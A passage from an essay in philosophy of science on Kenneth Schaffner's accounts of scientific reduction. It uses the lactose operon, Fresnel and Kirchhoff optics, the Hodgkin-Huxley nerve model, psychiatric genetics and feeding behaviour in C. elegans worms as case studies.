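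Monod did reason deductively. In *Enzymatic Cybernetics*, Gayon finds that Monod, writing just before the operon papers, preferred theoretical models and the hypothetico-deductive method, in which a scientist proposes a hypothesis, works out what it implies and tests the implications. The mating experiments fit this method well. But Monod was deducing predictions about which bacteria would make enzyme from hypotheses about control, whereas Schaffner's model requires deducing a biological theory from chemistry.

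Jacob later rejected reductionism in writing too. Rheinberger (2023) reports that some critics saw the idea of a genetic programme as a prime example of molecular biology's new reductionism, while Jacob, writing in 1970, thought it rescued the life sciences from reduction to physics and chemistry. He held that biologists must constantly refer to the "project" of an organism, which gives its structures their meaning. This is weaker evidence for Schaffner than the experiments are, because Jacob wrote it about a decade after them, in a reflection on biology as a whole, and scientists' later philosophy can differ a good deal from what they did at the time.

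### Theories that mix levels

If the operon theory is typical, biological theories may be hard to derive because of the kind of theory they are. In *Discovery and Explanation in Biology and Medicine*, Schaffner (1993) defends a semantic approach, which treats a theory as a family of models rather than a set of sentences with laws at the top. He describes typical biomedical theories as overlapping interlevel temporal models, and the operon theory illustrates each part of that description.

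The lactose operon model is interlevel because a single statement of it refers to a sugar, a protein, a stretch of DNA, a gene and a cell that has or lacks food. It is temporal because it describes a process, from the arrival of lactose to the repressor's return to the DNA once the sugar is gone. The models overlap because related systems share some features and differ in others. In the *E. coli* operon for making tryptophan, one of the building blocks of proteins, the repressor binds the DNA only when tryptophan is plentiful, so the chemical signal turns the genes off. The genes for arabinose, another sugar, need a regulating protein to turn them on. A biologist who knows the lactose system will recognise the other two but cannot deduce from it how they work.

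The simple rule "lactose turns the genes on" has exceptions even within one bacterium. If glucose is also available, the cell makes little of the enzyme, because strong production requires a second regulating protein that is active only when glucose is scarce. Gene control differs even more between organisms. Animal cells mostly control their genes one at a time and rely heavily on proteins that switch genes on. Monod and Jacob's 1961 claim that what holds for *E. coli* must also hold for elephants was therefore wrong about gene control, though it was nearly right about the genetic code.

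Schaffner distinguished how widely a generalisation applies from whether the same causes in the same conditions produce the same effects, so he did not conclude that biology lacks reliable generalisations. The operon theory applies narrowly, but within its range it supports firm predictions, including some about mutants that nobody has yet bred. It does not supply a law of wide scope, which Nagel's account of reduction would need.

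A small calculation shows how much chemistry can contribute, and where it stops. Suppose the repressor binds to and leaves the operator at random. The operator is then free for a fraction of the time f, given by

f = 1 / (1 + R/K)

where R is the amount of active repressor and K is the amount at which the operator is free exactly half the time. With invented numbers, let R be 999 times K when there is no lactose. The operator is then free one thousandth of the time. If lactose disables so much of the repressor that R falls to K, the operator is free half the time. If the cell makes enzyme in proportion to f, production rises 500-fold.

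This derives a cell's behaviour from facts about molecules, but the formula holds for any molecule that binds to a single site, in a cell or in a test tube. To apply it to lactose, a biologist has to add that this protein is a repressor, that this site controls those genes, and that lactose disables the protein. With those additions, the premises consist of general chemistry and most of the operon theory, which is the theory that was supposed to need reducing.

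It is hard to say where the operon theory belongs in the schema, which has room for a T1 and a T2*. If the theory is part of T1, then T2 has no matching theory of enzyme control, because classical genetics never had one. If it is T2, then T2 already refers to proteins and DNA and contains much of what a reduction would add. The philosopher Carl Craver notes that the GRR model often requires restricting the reducing theory, because the reduced theory covers only a special case. For the lactose operon, a biologist would have to restrict molecular biology until it was little more than a description of that operon.

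Craver also takes from Schaffner the idea that philosophers need a notion of theory that lets a theory persist as scientists gradually build and revise it. For example, biologists first thought the repressor was RNA and later found that it was a protein. If a theory were a fixed set of sentences, this revision would have ended the theory in 1966, but biologists rightly regarded it as an improvement to the theory they had.

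There is no strong reason to expect that biologists will eventually find general laws of gene control from which the lactose, tryptophan and arabinose systems follow as special cases. These systems are products of evolution, and natural selection can keep any arrangement that works well enough. Still, nothing in the operon's history rules out such laws, and a defender of the GRR model could reply that all this reflects the current state of biology rather than its nature.

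### Why Schaffner kept the GRR model

In the 1993 book, Schaffner compared the GRR model with the CM account. The CM account, which requires no derivation, fits the operon research far better. Jacob and Monod identified the repressor as a cause of the cell's behaviour, then found where it acts, and other researchers later worked out the molecular details. Faucher agrees that the CM account seems to describe how scientists establish reductions better. Schaffner reserved the GRR model for what he called "deeper logical questions", especially how scientists establish that a thing at one level is identical with a thing at another.

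The repressor shows why Schaffner cared about such identities. Jacob and Monod introduced it as whatever the i gene makes that keeps the z gene switched off. That it is a particular protein was a separate claim, which no definition could settle, and their first guess about its identity was wrong. Schaffner worried that the CM account could omit this identity, since one can describe how the product of i blocks z without specifying what that product is.

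Wimsatt thought this clarity required giving up too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, he argued repeatedly in the 1970s that the abstract structures of logical empiricism were a poor guide to how scientists discover and explain systems with several levels. Faucher reports that Wimsatt suggested in 1976 that Schaffner give up the GRR model altogether. Wimsatt's *Reductive Explanation* (1976), a paper for the same symposium at which Schaffner and Hull spoke, begins with questions that philosophers of reduction had left unsettled. One is especially awkward for Schaffner. If a translation between two theories need only be possible in principle, how can anyone judge whether it is possible when no one has produced it?

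Wimsatt offered an alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. He took reduction to be the causal explanation of a particular event. The scientist redescribes a higher-level situation in terms of its parts and looks for the parts that made a difference. To say what counts as making a difference, Wimsatt adapted an idea about probability from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. A factor A screens off another factor B from an event E if

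P(E | A and B) = P(E | A) ≠ P(E | B)

that is, if someone who already knows A learns nothing more about the chance of E from B. Let E be the event that a cell makes enzyme in the next few minutes, let B be the presence of lactose, and let A be the fact that the operator is free. With invented numbers, suppose a cell with a free operator has a 95 per cent chance of making enzyme, whether or not there is lactose around it. A cell with lactose around it has only a 90 per cent chance, because in some cells the repressor has not yet let go. The free operator then screens off the lactose.

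On Salmon's account, the lactose would now be irrelevant and could be left out of the explanation. Wimsatt objected that the effort an explanation takes also matters. Checking the operator in every cell is much harder than checking for lactose in the broth, and it adds little accuracy. A biologist can therefore accept that the molecular factor is more basic and still keep lactose in the explanation. Schaffner's schema doesn't provide this reason for mixing levels, because it covers only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, not how hard those premises are to obtain.

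Schaffner declined the advice. One reason he gave, according to Faucher, was that defenders of the CM account used "mechanism" without analysing it. The complaint was reasonable in 1976, because if nobody has said what a mechanism is, researchers who claim to have found one may mean only that they are satisfied. But Schaffner's own model depended on an equally unexamined word, because he never specified how close T2* must be to T2. His reason is therefore a better argument for keeping the GRR model for questions of identity, where it is precise, than for keeping it as an account of when a reduction has succeeded. Philosophers have since analysed mechanisms in detail, and by 2006 Faucher was describing the mechanist model as one that Schaffner had adopted.

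The disagreement was partly about what philosophers should be doing. Hull wrote in *Informal Aspects of Theory Reduction* that the speakers were divided over the nature of philosophy of science itself. Schaffner wanted to know what would justify the claim that one theory reduces to another, whereas Wimsatt wanted an account that working scientists could recognise and perhaps use.

### Whether scientists can reduce without trying to

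The 1974 thesis does not by itself show that molecular biologists failed to reduce anything, because researchers can achieve things they did not aim at. In the operon research, for example, a strategy that was more biological than chemical led to the isolation of a molecule, the repressor. Gilbert and Müller-Hill found it by searching cell extracts for something that bound a radioactive compound known to trigger enzyme production. They improved their chances by using a mutant whose repressor bound the compound unusually tightly, and they checked that extracts from bacteria without a working i gene showed no such binding. The earlier mating experiments had shown the chemists what to look for and given them the means to recognise it.

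How much it matters that biologists weren't aiming at reduction depends on what counts as a reduction. On the CM account, explaining the control of the lactose enzymes at a lower level counts, and biologists had done that by the late 1960s, whatever their aim. The GRR model requires a derivation, which no one would write out by accident. If no one was trying to write one, that is good evidence that none existed, but it is no evidence that one was impossible.

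Schaffner relied on this last possibility when he maintained that his model still captures the relation between the theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Wimsatt and Sarkar replied that a relation which holds only in principle may not be the one that matters for biological knowledge. The laboratory history cannot settle this dispute, but it gives Schaffner a reason to say what would count against the claim that reduction is possible in principle, since the absence of actual derivations evidently does not.

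The thesis is a stronger objection to the research advice that, according to Rosenberg, reductionists draw from their claim about explanation. That advice would have been poor in the operon case in 1958, even if the claim about explanation is true. Nagel had already warned that premature attempts at reduction could hold a science back, and he thought it pointless to ask whether one science reduces to another without specifying the stage each has reached. Wimsatt later complained of "wannabe reductionism", by which he meant telling scientists to pursue reduction without proposing how. A biologist in Monod's laboratory who received such advice would still have needed the idea of mating the bacteria.

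Antireductionists have sometimes drawn more from the paper than it contains. Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, lists it among the "criticisms (and concessions)" that made the reduction of classical genetics look doubtful. Schaffner did concede a point about practice, but nothing about whether the derivation is possible. Rosenberg (1997), in *Reductionism Redux*, identifies a stronger antireductionist principle, that higher-level processes sometimes best explain molecular ones. The 1974 argument does not support this principle, though the operon might seem to, since the arrival of food explains why a cell suddenly fills with a particular protein. The argument concerns which methods led to a discovery, and the best route to a discovery need not supply the best explanation afterwards.

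Schaffner's long-run forecast is the least supported part of the paper. He inferred it from the belief that organisms are chemical systems, which leaves the question about theories open. Five years later, *On the Reduction of Genetics to Molecular Biology* argued that Nagel's conditions do not apply to the operon. That was too soon to refute his forecast, but sequencing more genes would not obviously supply the general laws and matching terms that those conditions require.

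## What makes a reduction partial

In 1974 Schaffner expected that detailed research on organisms would eventually satisfy his model of reduction. By 2006 he was much less hopeful. *Reduction: The Cheshire Cat Problem and a Return to Roots* defends two theses. The first is that reductions of a whole theory or branch of science to a more fundamental one are "largely a myth". Physics has a few, which depend on special requirements, but the apparent examples in biology don't hold up on inspection. The second is that biologists instead get "fragmentary patchy explanations", which can be important enough to win a Nobel Prize.

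The title refers to the Cheshire Cat in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which slowly vanishes until only its grin remains. The missing body stands for a sweeping reduction, such as deriving classical genetics as a whole, and the grin for the explanations that survive, such as how lactose turns on a few bacterial genes.

Both theses concern what scientists have achieved, and neither shows that a complete reduction of biology is impossible. Schaffner advised spending less effort on models of reduction and returning to an older question, what a scientific explanation is. He divides an explanation into field elements, which are the background of a research field, and a preferred causal model system, the specific causal model that a research article proposes. This division doesn't settle how much can be missing before a partial reduction counts as a failed one. *Ernest Nagel and Reduction*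 (2012) approaches that question through a nearly complete reduction in physics.

### Deriving optics from Maxwell's equations

Even textbook reductions in physics are not strict derivations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* gives the example of Galileo's law that a body near the ground falls with constant acceleration. Newton's theory implies that the acceleration depends on the distance from the earth's centre, so it is about 0.003 per cent smaller at the top of a 100-metre tower than at the bottom. Newton's theory therefore strictly contradicts Galileo's law and implies only an approximation to it. Nagel had used this case as a prime example of reduction. In 1970 he accepted that it involves approximation, but replied that approximations can be included among the auxiliary assumptions of the deduction.

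Schaffner's preferred example is optics. Augustin Fresnel, a French physicist, worked out in the 1820s how much light a surface such as glass reflects. He treated light as a vibration in an elastic ether that fills all space, which physicists no longer believe in. Let i be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and t the same angle for the ray inside the glass. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, Fresnel's sine law gives the height of the reflected wave as a fraction of the incoming one:

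R = −sin(i − t) / sin(i + t)

The minus sign means that the reflected wave is upside down. A similar law, with tangents in place of sines, applies to light that vibrates at right angles to this. If light passes from air into ordinary glass at 30 degrees, t is about 19.5 degrees and R is about −0.24. Brightness is proportional to the square of the wave's height, so the glass reflects about 5.8 per cent of this light.

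Arnold Sommerfeld, a German theoretical physicist, derived modified versions of both laws from Maxwell's equations in his lectures on optics, published in 1950. In simplified form, the argument for the sine law runs like this:

1. Restrict Maxwell's equations to a flat boundary between two transparent materials.
2. The equations require the electric field along the boundary to be the same on both sides. If the incoming wave has height 1, the reflected wave height R and the transmitted wave height S, then 1 + R = S.
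3. A similar requirement on the magnetic field gives a(1 − R) = bS, where a = (n1/μ1) cos i and b = (n2/μ2) cos t. Here n measures how much each material slows light, and μ measures how readily it magnetises.
4. Solving the two equations gives R = (a − b)/(a + b).
5. A reduction function identifies the vibration in a light wave with the oscillation of the electric field, so this R is the quantity that Fresnel's law describes.

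If μ is the same on both sides, it cancels out, and the ordinary law of refraction (n1 sin i = n2 sin t) turns the result into Fresnel's law. The formula in step 4 is therefore T2*, the corrected law, which includes μ, while Fresnel's law, T2, leaves it out. For ordinary glass and air, the two values of μ differ by only about one part in a hundred thousand, which explains why Fresnel's law worked so well although the ether does not exist. For a hypothetical material that slows light exactly as glass does but has a μ ten per cent higher, the corrected law gives a reflection of 3.8 per cent at 30 degrees, while Fresnel's law gives 5.8 per cent.

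This is close to everything Schaffner wanted from a reduction. The link between the vocabularies is also unusually simple, since it takes only one identity, whereas genetics would need a long list of molecular conditions. In a 1967 passage quoted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, the philosopher Lawrence Sklar insists that light waves are not correlated with electromagnetic waves, because they *are* electromagnetic waves.

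### Where diffraction escapes the derivation

Optics also covers diffraction, the bending and spreading of light at edges and through small openings, and there the derivation is much less tidy. *Ernest Nagel and Reduction* stresses that some of the equations Sommerfeld used are simpler than the "complex and rigorous" ones in Maxwell's theory. Maxwell's equations describe an electric and a magnetic field, each with three components, and these affect one another at the edges of a screen. The usual theory of diffraction replaces all six with a single quantity u that obeys

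∇²u + k²u = 0

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength, and the first term measures how u at a point differs from its average nearby. In empty space each component of Maxwell's fields does obey this equation separately. Near the edge of a slit, a theory with only one component can't represent how they interact.

Gustav Kirchhoff's method, from the 1880s, adds two assumptions about a screen with an opening in it. In the opening, the light is just as it would be if there were no screen. Immediately behind the solid part of the screen, u is zero, and so is the rate at which u changes as one moves away from the screen. Adding up the contributions from every point of the opening then gives the pattern of light further off. For a slit of width w, the first dark band appears at an angle θ where

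sin θ = (wavelength) / w

With green light of 500 nanometres and a slit a tenth of a millimetre wide, the dark band falls 5 millimetres from the centre of a wall one metre away. Experiments agree very well with this and the rest of the pattern, as long as the opening is many times wider than the wavelength. When the opening is no wider than about the wavelength, the pattern also depends on the direction in which the light vibrates and on the material of the screen, and the method accounts for neither.

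Kirchhoff's assumptions also contradict each other. If a wave obeys the equation for u, and both u and its rate of change are zero on some patch of surface, then u must be zero everywhere behind the screen. Taken literally, the premises imply that no light gets through the slit. This is awkward for Nagel's 1970 reply, because an approximation can be an auxiliary assumption in a deduction only if it is consistent with the other premises. Otherwise, anything follows from the contradiction. *Nagel on reduction* similarly concludes, on more general grounds, that Nagel saw that approximation was relevant but not how much of his model it would change.

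Maxwell's theory determines how light diffracts at any screen, and in 1896 Sommerfeld found an exact solution for the straight edge of a perfectly conducting sheet. Exact solutions exist for only a few shapes. For others, physicists can calculate the fields numerically, which explains the light pattern in each case but does not yield Kirchhoff's theory. So Maxwell's theory, T1, can account for diffraction even though Kirchhoff's older theory remains only roughly connected to it.

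Schaffner concludes that optics is a good example of his GRR model, although the reduction relies on analogy and is not rigorous throughout. He says it fails "at the margins", which seems a fair description of how much of optics is affected. But the model allows approximation in the comparison between T2 and T2*, and requires the derivation of T2* from T1 to be strictly deductive. In diffraction, that derivation is itself approximate. If this happens in the best case physics can offer, strict derivability is a poor test for telling complete reductions from partial ones.

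### Complete reductions with exceptions

The 2012 paper generalizes from this. According to a reader's summary, *Schaffner, Kenneth*, it proposes that philosophers treat a partial reduction as a complete reduction with exceptions. A partial reduction still requires linked terms and a derivation, but the analyst also states where the derivation fails. For optics, one could write that Maxwell's theory, with the identity between light and electromagnetic waves, yields a corrected version of optics, except for light at openings not much wider than its wavelength.

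That last clause identifies the exceptions without referring to whether the derivation fails, so anyone can measure a slit and know, before doing any calculation, whether the reduction is supposed to cover it. If the clause read "except where the derivation fails", no failure could count against the reduction. Specifying in advance what the reduction covers is harder in the dominance example from genetics, because nobody has a full list of the ways dominance arises.

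The proposal also fits some sciences better than others. Optics is a mostly finished reduction with a few gaps at the edges. Behavioural genetics has only a few finished patches, and it would be odd to describe it as a complete reduction of behaviour with nearly all behaviour as the exception. A defender could make the exceptions few again by choosing a smaller T2, for example the control of lactose enzymes in *E. coli* instead of all gene control. But any explanation can be made to look complete by shrinking the thing explained. To say how partial a reduction is, one has to choose T2 beforehand and keep it fixed.

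Schaffner's other addition helps with this by requiring that the hypotheses and theories on both sides be codified enough to judge whether the reduction has succeeded. "Codified" means roughly that somebody has written down what the theory claims, in terms whose meaning is settled in the field. Nagel had already assumed something similar. Sommerfeld's derivation meets the condition easily because optics and electromagnetism both already existed as equations.

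The condition partly answers Wimsatt's 1976 question about translations that are possible only in principle. On the 2012 view, nobody can judge whether such a translation is possible until both theories are codified enough to permit a test. That would make Schaffner's earlier forecast about biology premature, because the available evidence can't show whether it is true or false. The condition doesn't specify how much codification is enough, and a general answer would be hard to give. A fair practical test might be whether two competent people who disagree about the reduction could agree on what result would settle it.

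### Sweeping and creeping reduction

Schaffner returned to these ideas in his book *Behaving* (2016), whose fifth chapter has the same title as the 2006 paper. According to Kaplan's review, the book distinguishes sweeping reductionism from creeping reductionism. Sweeping reductionism is the hope that some very powerful biological theory might explain all of psychology and psychiatry. In creeping reductionism, "bit by bit we get fragmentary explanations using interlevel mechanisms". The two differ mainly in scope. A creeping reduction can explain its own small area in great detail, and Schaffner thought that such work could unify and deepen an area even if it never connected with work on other areas.

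Schaffner's evidence against sweeping reduction comes from the worm *C. elegans*, which has about a thousand cells and simple behaviour. If a single theory could explain an animal's behaviour from its genes, it should be easiest to find in this worm. But Schaffner drew eight rules from the research, and most of them count against simple derivations. One gene affects many neurons, and many genes affect each neuron. The same is true of neurons and behaviours. Chance affects how the connections between neurons form, genes modify one another's effects, and the environment changes behaviour both immediately and over the worm's lifetime.

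These rules undermine the one-to-one reduction functions that the GRR model needs, because no gene or neuron corresponds to a behaviour on its own. Schaffner still thought researchers could separate the effects of different causes, and he rejected the stronger claim that no one could predict an organism's traits even with total information about its genes and environment. The worm is supposed to be the easiest case, so if sweeping reduction fails there, it is unlikely to do better with people. This argument assumes that the worm is easier to reduce than larger animals, which seems likely, though evolution might in principle have produced a larger animal with genes and neurons that map more neatly onto behaviour.

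Kaplan also reports that Schaffner considers explanations of behaviour partial reductions for three reasons. They refer to things at several levels (such as genes, proteins and neurons), leave some steps in the pathway unidentified, and work for only some instances of a behaviour. An explanation can have any of these features without the others.

### Three ways to fall short

The theory of the nerve impulse is a good test case because it is one of biology's greatest successes and consists of equations. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their model of the impulse in 1952 and shared a Nobel Prize in 1963. Schaffner discussed the model in a 2008 article. The article's abstract on PhilPeople calls the model an "emergent unifier" and says biologists can extend such models by analogy to other organisms.

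Hodgkin and Huxley worked on a nerve fibre of the squid that is thick enough to hold a wire. Their main equation is

C dV/dt = I − gNa·m³h·(V − ENa) − gK·n⁴·(V − EK) − gL·(V − EL)

V is the voltage across the fibre's outer membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current that the experimenter sends in. The next three terms are flows of charged atoms through the membrane: sodium, potassium and a small leak. Each g is how easily those atoms can cross when the membrane is fully open to them, and each E is the voltage at which their flow stops. The numbers m, h and n range from 0 to 1, describe how open the membrane is, and change with the voltage. When V rises a little, sodium enters and raises V further. Then h falls, which stops the sodium from entering, while potassium flows out. This produces a brief spike that travels along the fibre.

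A reduction can leave out some of the phenomena. The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the squid's giant fibre well, but many other nerve cells have currents that the model lacks, and some of these cells fire in bursts or fire more slowly under a steady stimulus. Biologists add terms to the model for each kind of cell, but they have to measure these terms because they cannot deduce them from the squid.

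Some links can also be approximate. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the powers in m³h and n⁴, and the curves for how fast m, h and n change, to fit their measurements. They then calculated that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, while the measured speed was 21.2. The calculated speed is about 11 per cent too low, though still impressively close for a number they had not fitted directly. A better account of the membrane could make such a figure more accurate without extending the model to any new kind of cell.

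Finally, the reduction is partial because some causes stay at a higher level. The voltage V depends on charge spread over a stretch of membrane, not on any one molecule, yet it controls whether the molecules open. The current I stands for whatever sets off the impulse, which in a living squid is often a threat, since the giant fibres help the squid flee. Biologists later identified the proteins that let sodium and potassium through, but the explanation still refers to voltage and the stimulus.

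Schaffner supplies most of the material for this three-way division but does not make it himself. The omission of phenomena and the presence of several levels both come from him. The first corresponds to the exceptions he discussed in 2012 and to the behaviours that an explanation fails to cover in *Behaving*. Approximation is also a constant theme in his work, but he allowed it in reductions he counted as successful. Treating it as a separate way of being partial is an addition to his account, as is the claim that the three are independent. He also lists unidentified steps, which do not fit neatly under any of the three. Hodgkin and Huxley's model had a large one, since in 1952 nobody knew what in the membrane opened and closed.

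Separating these shortfalls is useful because each calls for a different response. Studying more cases can fill in omitted phenomena, and better mathematics or measurement can improve an approximation. Neither will necessarily remove a higher-level cause, and there may be no clear reason to remove it. Schaffner did not regard such causes as barriers to reduction. Faucher reports that Schaffner had concluded in 1994 that a reference to the environment is no argument against reducibility in principle, and that Schaffner's 2006 paper introduced the term "pragmatic emergence", which Faucher applies to such cases. The idea is roughly that scientists may keep a higher-level cause in an explanation for practical reasons, without implying that it is independent of molecules.

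The optics case differs from the nerve impulse on this point. Everything in Sommerfeld's derivation is at the level of fields and materials, and it covers nearly all the phenomena, so the reduction is partial almost entirely because of approximation. Ranking reductions on a single scale of completeness would obscure this difference.

### Patchy reductionism in psychiatry

The psychiatrist and geneticist Kenneth Kendler reached a similar conclusion from the clinical side. In *Toward a Philosophical Structure for Psychiatry* (2005), he argued that his field should aim for "patchy reductionism" with the goal of "piecemeal integration", explaining the causes of illness bit by bit. He expected no more "spirochete-like" discoveries, a reference to the syphilis bacterium, which doctors had found to be the single cause of a form of insanity that once filled many asylum beds. Most disorders, he argued,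 have many causes that act on several levels, so he preferred a plurality of explanations to any approach that allows only one kind.

Bulimia was one of Kendler's examples. People may develop it when they have a genetic predisposition and live in a culture that prizes slim bodies. He cited a study that found a marked increase in disordered eating among girls in Fiji after television arrived. Kendler accepted that cultural ideals exist in people's brains, but doubted that basic brain biology is an efficient place to study them. In terms of the three shortfalls, he was defending explanations that leave some causes at a higher level, and he thought it would be a mistake to wait until those causes were removed.

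It is unclear whether Kendler took the phrase "patchy reductionism" from Schaffner. Kendler used it in print in 2005, a year before Schaffner's paper used "fragmentary patchy explanations", but he could have met the idea in conversation or in Schaffner's earlier work on reductionism in psychiatry, which began in 1992. Kendler credited the notion of small, local integrations across levels to a chapter by Mitchell and colleagues on kinds of explanatory pluralism. PhilPeople lists a 2011 article by Kendler and Schaffner on the dopamine hypothesis of schizophrenia, and a 2012 chapter in which Schaffner comments on Kendler. The dates fit a shared line of thought, with influence possibly running both ways, but there is no good evidence that Kendler borrowed from Schaffner in 2005.

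The joint article also illustrates why Schaffner wanted a condition about codification. In its simplest form, the dopamine hypothesis holds that overactivity of the signalling chemical dopamine causes schizophrenia. It has been the most prominent causal theory in psychiatry, but it has changed considerably, and Kendler and Schaffner were generally sceptical of it by the end of their review. A hypothesis that keeps changing is hard to test as a reduction, because its supporters can count each version's successes and revise the hypothesis to accommodate its failures. To test it, researchers would have to specify which symptoms it explains and where in the brain the overactivity occurs.

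Judging a reduction requires explicit statements, but they don't guarantee that T2 describes a single thing. *Explanatory Pluralism and Patchy Reductionism*, a letter responding to Kendler, criticized the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis for grouping symptoms under a label without mentioning their causes. The manual is codified, since it lists criteria that two doctors can check. But if a label covers patients whose illnesses have different causes, a biologist who tries to explain "schizophrenia" may be looking for one mechanism where there are several.

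A partial reduction needs some part of the pathway from genes to behaviour, which a heritability estimate does not provide, however high it is. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences between them. Estimates for major depression are around 40 per cent, but this does not mean that geneticists have explained 40 per cent of depression. Kaplan points out that the risk of divorce has perhaps the same heritability, at least in some environments, and no one thinks that there are genes for divorce. He also notes that Schaffner's book quotes the psychologist Eric Turkheimer and colleagues, who wrote that "personality is heritable, but it has no genetic mechanism".

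Researchers can shorten the pathway by explaining simpler traits first. For schizophrenia, Schaffner discusses candidates such as abnormal eye-tracking and poor working memory, which may lie between the genes and the diagnosis. Kaplan judged that, when Schaffner's book came out, large searches of the genome had mostly failed to find the variants behind differences in human behaviour. Bigger studies have since found many for schizophrenia, nearly all with tiny effects. In a 2018 letter to the journal Inference, Schaffner highlighted a result that appeared after the book went to press. Aswin Sekar and colleagues had traced part of the genetic risk for schizophrenia to a gene for a protein called C4, and suggested that too much of the protein makes the developing brain remove too many connections between nerve cells.

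That is a creeping reduction of the kind Schaffner described, linking a gene, a protein, the wiring of the brain and an illness. It is partial because the variants raise the risk only modestly, most of the disorder's causes lie elsewhere, and no one has yet identified how lost connections lead to hearing voices.

The same letter quotes the neuroscientist Steven Hyman, who warns that using the new genetic results will mean giving up "long-successful reductionist approaches" to what genes do. Hyman is concerned about the number of genes involved. If hundreds or thousands of variants each contribute a little, and their effects depend on one another, explaining them one at a time may never add up to an account of the illness. This is a more serious problem for creeping reduction than anything in the optics case, because it puts in doubt whether the patches can be joined. Schaffner still expected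 behavioural and psychiatric genetics to offer much stronger explanations than evolutionary accounts of human behaviour do. He called the complexity real and the work unfinished, and did not claim to know how the pieces would fit together.

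## How a fragmentary explanation is built: social feeding in a worm

Schaffner also worked out what a single patch of a creeping reduction contains. He analyzes individual research articles, in which scientists argue for a cause of one phenomenon. He set out this analysis in a 2006 paper, which was included in the reader for the 2007 Seven Pines Symposium on emergence in physics and biology. The paper's main example is a set of experiments on why some *C. elegans* worms feed alone while others crowd together.

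### Field elements and the preferred model

Every scientific field has a stock of theories, mechanisms, generalisations and experiments, roughly what its standard textbooks contain. An article draws on a small part of this stock, which Schaffner calls the field elements (FE). They include the rival explanations that the article's authors consider possible and usually rank, at least roughly. Schaffner compares this list of rivals to a differential diagnosis, the set of diseases that a doctor considers before settling on one.

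The chosen candidate, worked out in more detail, is the preferred causal model system (PCMS). It can be as simple as the grid that shows what happens when two carriers each pass on one of their two copies of a gene, which may be all a doctor needs to explain why a child has cystic fibrosis. It can also be as elaborate as the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse. Either way, it contains generalisations about how its parts behave, which may hold for one strain, one species or all mammals. Biologists often put these generalisations in the legend under a diagram.

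Schaffner also gives the idea a logical form. If G1, G2 and so on up to Gn are the generalisations, the model is the single long statement

G1 and G2 and … and Gn

A real system fits the model if every part of this statement is true of it. The claim that the worms in a particular dish fit the model is a hypothesis that may be false. To explain the worms' behaviour, the scientist identifies them with the system in the model and shows that the behaviour is a causal consequence of how such a system works. Schaffner limits the account to "local" explanations, which use the theories that a field accepts at one time. Explanations that span a scientific revolution would need a more complicated treatment.

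The scheme grew out of Schaffner's earlier work on the same worm. In 1998 he drew up his eight rules about genes and behaviour. In *Behavior at the Organismal and Molecular Levels* (2000), he compared two ways of studying the worm, behavioural genetics and the mathematical modelling of its nerve cells, and used them to sketch a "field and focus" model of explanation. The field later became the FE and the focus became the PCMS. The modelling showed that quantitative derivations are sometimes possible. Shawn Lockery's group had computed a crawling worm's path from a theory of its neurons, and the result agreed with the paths of real worms. Schaffner remarked in 2006 that such explanations quickly become extraordinarily complicated, and he chose a qualitative one as his main example.

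A causal explanation of this kind need not be a reduction. After reviewing Eric Kandel's models of learning in the sea snail *Aplysia*, Schaffner concluded that an explanation is at least partly reductive if it meets three further conditions:

1. The things that do the explaining are parts of the organism or process, and scientists can study them at least partly in isolation.
2. The thing explained is a larger-scale property or end state, typically one that involves many parts together.
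3. Explicit statements connect the description of the whole with the description of the parts. Some of these report causes and effects, but the critical ones are identities, such as the statement that a gene is a certain stretch of DNA.

The third condition is Nagel's connectability. Schaffner leaves out Nagel's other requirement, derivability, which is a large concession from someone who proposed the GRR model. Scientists still have to show that the behaviour results from their model.

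### One amino acid and two ways of feeding

*C. elegans* is about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite, the common sex, has 302 neurons, which form about 5,000 chemical and 700 electrical connections with one another. The worm has about 19,000 genes, and biologists have sequenced all of them. In the laboratory it lives on agar, a firm jelly, and eats a thin layer of bacteria called a lawn. These facts are field elements, since anyone who writes about the worm can take them for granted.

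In 1998 the neurobiologists Mario de Bono and Cornelia Bargmann compared two kinds of worm. Solitary feeders move slowly on a lawn and spread out over it, while social feeders keep moving fast and bunch together, often near the edge. De Bono and Bargmann traced the difference to a gene, *npr-1*, which codes for the receptor protein NPR-1. The receptor resembles a family of proteins that influence feeding in many other animals. The two kinds of worm differ in the amino acid at position 215 of NPR-1. Solitary strains have valine there and social strains have phenylalanine, because one letter of the DNA is a G in solitary strains and a T in social ones.

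Two experiments indicated that this difference matters. Worms from a solitary strain became social when *npr-1* stopped working, and worms from a wild social strain became solitary when researchers inserted the valine version of the gene. These results suggest that NPR-1 suppresses clumping and that the valine version does so more effectively. A later review, *The FMRFamide-Like Peptide Family in Nematodes*, describes the phenylalanine version as having partly lost its function.

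De Bono and Bargmann wrote that a single mutation can produce all the behavioural differences between the two kinds of worm, which also include their speed and how they burrow into the agar. This explains a difference between strains, but not how any worm comes to join a clump. Potter and Luo (2003), commenting on later work, still asked how one changed amino acid could alter the behaviour of a living animal. In 1998, De Bono and Bargmann offered several possible answers but did not choose between them, because nobody knew which cells NPR-1 works in or which molecules activate it. In Schaffner's terms, they had a list of candidates but no PCMS for the mechanism.

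### What the 2002 experiments took away

De Bono, Bargmann and three colleagues published a PCMS in *Nature* in 2002. They started with worms that fed socially, in clumps, because of a fault in *npr-1*. They then looked for faults in a second gene, or losses of particular neurons, that would stop the clumping. If a fault in a gene or the loss of a neuron stops the clumping, that gene or neuron probably helps to cause it.

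| Further change to worms with a faulty *npr-1* gene | How the worms fed |
|---|---|
| None | socially |
| Fault in *osm-9* or *ocr-2* | significantly more often alone |
| Fault in *odr-4* or *odr-8* | less socially |
| Fault in *odr-4* or *ocr-2*, plus a fault in *osm-3* | socially again |
| Laser kills both the ASH and the ADL neurons | alone |
| Laser kills only ASH or only ADL | socially |

The genes in the second and third rows suggested that the worm's senses were involved in social feeding. *osm-9* and *ocr-2* code for parts of a channel, a pore that lets charged atoms into a sensory neuron. Worms need these genes to approach attractive chemicals and avoid harmful ones. *odr-4* and *odr-8* help deliver smell receptors to the hair-like endings of certain sensory neurons.

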